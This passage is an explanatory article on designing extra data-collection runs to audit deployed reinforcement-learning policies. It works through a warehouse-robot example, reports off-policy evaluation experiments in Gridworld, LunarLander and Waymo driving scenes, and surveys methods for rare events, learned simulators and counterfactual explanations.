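The robot example is simple enough to work out by hand. The robot picks its route at the start, so any split of the 100 trips is feasible. The corridor already has 900 records for a route that makes up only 20% of deployed trips, so it gets none. The other two routes should end up with records in proportion to their deployed shares, and the yard's 75% is 15 times the dock's 5%. If d new trips go to the dock, the yard will have 100 + (100 − d) records, so:

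200 − d = 15d, which gives d = 12.5

The auditor therefore sends 12 or 13 trips to the dock and the rest through the yard.

Suppose the dock's gate is closed half the time, and the robot goes through the yard when it is closed. Getting 12 trips into the dock then takes about 25 attempts. An auditor who did not know about the gate would see in the first round that only about half the attempts succeeded, and would allow for that in the next design.

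Even the best design leaves some mismatch when the budget is small. The 900 corridor trips would make up 20% of the records only if the total reached 4,500, which would take 3,500 new trips. With fewer new trips, the auditor still has to reweight.

### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues compared designed runs with random runs and with runs of the deployed policy in three simulated settings. These are typical results for small budgets, where lower is better:

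| Test | Logs | New runs | Measure | Logs alone | Random | Deployed policy | Designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 100 | 5 | Squared error | 8.81 | 8.49 | 0.74 | 0.085 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 50 | Squared error | 120.7 | 162.3 | 74.9 | 28.1 |
| Waymo scenes | 1,000 | 50 | Error × 100 | 3.82 | 3.14 | 2.34 | 1.13 |

In Gridworld, an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal, but the logging policy mostly stayed on the near side. The estimate from the logs alone was useless because its typical error was about 3.0 (the square root of 8.81), as large as the deployed policy's true score of 3.0. Five runs of the deployed policy reduced the typical error to about 0.9, and five designed runs reduced it to 0.3. With 500 logs and no new runs, the typical error was still 2.4. Random runs did much worse here than in the robot example because an agent moving at random seldom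 gets around a wall, while a robot choosing among three routes will soon try the dock.

In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the deployed policy differed from the logging policy only near the ground, where it sometimes fired a side engine. Designed runs gave the lowest error of the three kinds in all 15 combinations of log size and budget. But a doubly robust estimate from 5,000 logs did slightly better than ten designed runs added to the same logs, so a better estimator can sometimes replace a very small number of new runs.

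The driving study used nine-second traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The logs followed the recorded human drivers, and the deployed policy was a learned driver. The audit estimated the learned driver's penalty for leaving the road or hitting something. Doubling the logs from 1,000 to 2,000 left the error from logs alone almost unchanged, at 3.77. The probes ran in a simulator, so the study did not test the method on real roads.

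The advantage of designed runs shrinks as the budget grows. In Gridworld, running the deployed policy was slightly better than designing runs with 200 logs and 100 new runs (0.006 against 0.008), and the two methods tied when the auditor added 200 runs to either 200 or 500 logs. In the driving study with 500 logs and 100 new runs, running the deployed policy gave an error of 1.55 and designed runs gave 1.72, a difference well within the noise.

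Adding more designed runs did not always help, either. With 1,000 driving logs, the error was 1.13 after 50 designed runs but 1.43 after 100 and 1.39 after 200, while the error with deployed-policy runs fell steadily. The higher errors may be due to chance, or the method may have reached a limit set by how it groups similar situations or models the car's movement.

### Assumptions that could mislead the design

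CAD needs the deployed policy's probability for every action in any state the auditor asks about. A company can usually provide this for its own robot, but an outside auditor of a chatbot may see only the replies.

CAD also assumes that the environment has not changed since the logging policy's runs. This assumption is especially risky for designed runs, because the method sends few probes to places that the logs cover well. If the site's owner has put a ramp in the corridor since last year, the auditor will see 900 old corridor trips in the logs and conclude that no new ones are needed. A sensible precaution is to use a few runs to repeat well-covered situations and check that the outcomes still match the logs.

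In settings with continuous states, such as driving, the error guarantee holds only if the auditor decides how to group situations before collecting the data for the estimate. CAD builds its groups from the same logs it later uses for the estimate, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover this.

### When to run the deployed policy, or another existing agent

For single decisions, Tucker and Joachims prove that if the deployed policy is deterministic, it is the best source of new data, because it always takes the one action that matters to the estimate in each situation. They also tested policies that recommend news articles, adding 100 new records to 900 logged ones. Designed data gave much lower variance than data from the deployed policy across a broad range of settings, but the two tied when the deployed policy was nearly deterministic and differed most from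 the logging policy.

Runs of the deployed policy are also practical because the auditor can average them without weights and compare the result with the reweighted estimate. They may also reveal situations that nobody thought to include in the state description, which a design based on that description could miss.

If the auditor already has some on-policy data, choosing the next action at random from the deployed policy can be wasteful. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Robust On-Policy Sampling for Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*. Two equally likely actions give rewards of 2 and 4, so the true average is 3. Suppose three runs have produced two 2s and one 4. If the auditor samples the fourth action from the policy, the expected average of all four runs is 2.75. If the auditor chooses the action with reward 4, the average is exactly 3. Their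 method therefore favours actions that have appeared less often than expected under the deployed policy.

Some auditors cannot build a new policy and can only pay for more runs by existing agents. *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers* (Biswas and Zhu, 2026) studies this problem for single decisions. After each purchase, its method buys the next record from the affordable agent that offers the largest reduction in variance per unit of cost. If the auditor lacks yard trips, an agent that takes the yard half the time may be a better buy than one that takes it 80% of the time but costs twice as much. When evaluating several policies, the method concentrates on the one with the most uncertain estimate. It does not plan for a fixed total, so the data remain useful if the money runs out early.

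A company can also prevent gaps while collecting the logs. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) considers how to set the logging policy's action probabilities so that later policies, including unknown ones, are easier to evaluate. Last year's robot could have made occasional trips to the dock, if that was safe.

### Designing runs for descriptions and rare events

CAD is meant for estimating average performance, and its design treats outcomes as equally variable everywhere. For a descriptive claim, such as how often the robot has near-misses or overrides warnings, the auditor should also consider how common the behaviour is in each situation. Tucker and Joachims include the average squared outcome in their design. For a behaviour that either happens or does not, this is simply its rate, so the ideal number of records is proportional to:

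deployed share × √rate

If the auditor expects near-misses on 10% of yard trips and 40% of dock trips, the yard should have 7.5 times as many records as the dock instead of 15 times. About 24 of the 100 new trips, instead of 12, should then go to the dock. If the claim concerns only late trips, the auditor should also calculate the deployed shares from late trips alone.

These rates are guesses, since the auditor is collecting the data to measure them. Tucker and Joachims show that a wrong guess above zero does not bias the estimate, although it may waste runs. A guess of zero is dangerous because the design may then assign no runs to that situation. This is a serious problem for rare events. If no logged trip ended in a collision, the observed rate is zero everywhere, which gives the design no basis for choosing where to assign runs.

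One solution is to use the highest collision rate consistent with the records. A hundred trips in the yard without a collision put its rate below about 3%, while the dock's rate could be anything up to 100%. With these limits, the formula assigns about 56 of the 100 new trips to the dock.

Studying a rare event may also require runs that deliberately make it more common. Suppose the robot enters a narrow passage on one trip in 1,000, collides on 10% of those trips, and never collides anywhere else. Its overall collision rate is one in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary trips have a 90% chance of including no collision. If the auditor sends all 1,000 trips through the passage, about 100 will end in a collision. Dividing the collision rate in the passage by 1,000 then gives the overall rate to within about 10%. This works only if the auditor knows where the danger is. Such runs belong in a simulator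 or on a closed course. Li and colleagues leave the design of probes for unusually bad outcomes to future work.

Testing claims about the robot's reasons requires a different choice of runs. Runs chosen to match how often the deployed robot encounters each situation would exclude the situations that best distinguish between two reasons, such as a warning when no forklift is present.

### Runs inside a learned model

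If real runs are too expensive or dangerous, the auditor can run the deployed policy inside a simulator learned from the logs. Simulated runs avoid both problems, but they add no new information about the environment. Last year's trips did not include the dock, so a model trained on them can only extrapolate the near-miss rate there. A million simulated trips would measure that extrapolation precisely without making it more accurate. The model's small errors can also compound over a run, just as small disagreements between policies do.

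CAD uses learned models in a more limited way. In the landing and driving tests, it trained five neural networks to predict the next state, then ran the deployed policy inside them to estimate where it would go. The final estimate took outcomes only from real records (or, in these tests, from the simulator that stood in for reality). A modelling error can therefore send probes to the wrong places or distort the weights, but it cannot add made-up near-misses to the estimate. Suppose the true near-miss rate in the dock is 40%, and the model puts the robot there on 2% of trips instead of 5%, with the yard making up the difference. The estimate would be 8.8% instead of 9.7%. A few real runs of the deployed policy would help check the model's forecast of where the robot goes.

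Runs designed in an inaccurate simulator may also be less informative than expected in the real environment. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, address this with two competing algorithms. One searches for plausible changes to the environment that would make the estimate as noisy as possible, and the other chooses a data-collecting policy that limits the noise in that worst case. In their experiments, the resulting policies were less sensitive to changes in the environment than those from existing methods. The method protects only against changes within the range the auditor allows for.

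Another option is to alter a recorded run instead of simulating a new one from scratch. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train models to predict how a recorded run would have gone with different actions but the same chance events. Such a model could predict what would have happened if the robot had braked earlier by keeping the recorded pedestrians and changing only what depends on the braking. They found these models easier to learn than ordinary ones when the environment is harder to predict than the effects of the agent's actions. They used the models to train agents, not to audit them, and an auditor would still have to check the case where braking changes what the pedestrians do.

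### Showing people unfamiliar situations

New runs can also help people understand an agent. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, pause an agent partway through a run and let a separate exploring policy steer it somewhere unfamiliar. The original agent then takes over, and people watch a video of what it does. Steering the agent there, instead of placing it there, ensures the situation is one it could reach.

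The user study used a simple grid of four rooms. The agent had learned to reach a goal from one room, and participants had to judge what it would do from others. Each participant watched ten videos of either random runs from the familiar room, runs from that room in which the agent was most certain of its action, or runs from the unfamiliar situations.

In the first task, participants had to pick the agent's real behaviour from three videos. Those who had seen unfamiliar situations were right 36.4% of the time, compared with 14.6% for those shown the most-certain runs and 4% for those shown random runs. The difference was statistically significant, but guessing would have scored 33.3%, and each group had only ten people. The new videos seem to have done more to prevent a false impression than to create an accurate one. In the second task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed,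 and their scores of 69%, 64% and 63% did not differ significantly.

The study's exploring policy was hand-written and could cover the whole grid evenly, which would be much harder to arrange in a warehouse. Data spread evenly across situations also does not show how often the agent will meet each one. The researchers expect the method to be of little use if the new environment contains situations the agent could not have reached in the old one, or if actions have different effects throughout the new environment.

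Later studies have also had mixed results. *RACCER* (2023) shows people a similar situation in which the agent would act differently, and which the agent could reach through a short, reliable series of actions. In a study with 121 participants, people who saw these examples predicted the agent's actions correctly 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for people who saw examples from a method without the reachability requirement. The RACCER group was no better at choosing which of two agents suited a stated goal.

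*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) searches for small changes to an agent's recent actions that would have prevented a failure. It found such changes for 89% of crashes in a simulated highway task. In a study with 60 people, however, showing non-experts the alternative actions did not help them diagnose or correct failures better than showing them only which actions to change. The search needs access to the environment or a model of it, and Gajcin and Dusparic leave auditing from recorded data alone to future work.
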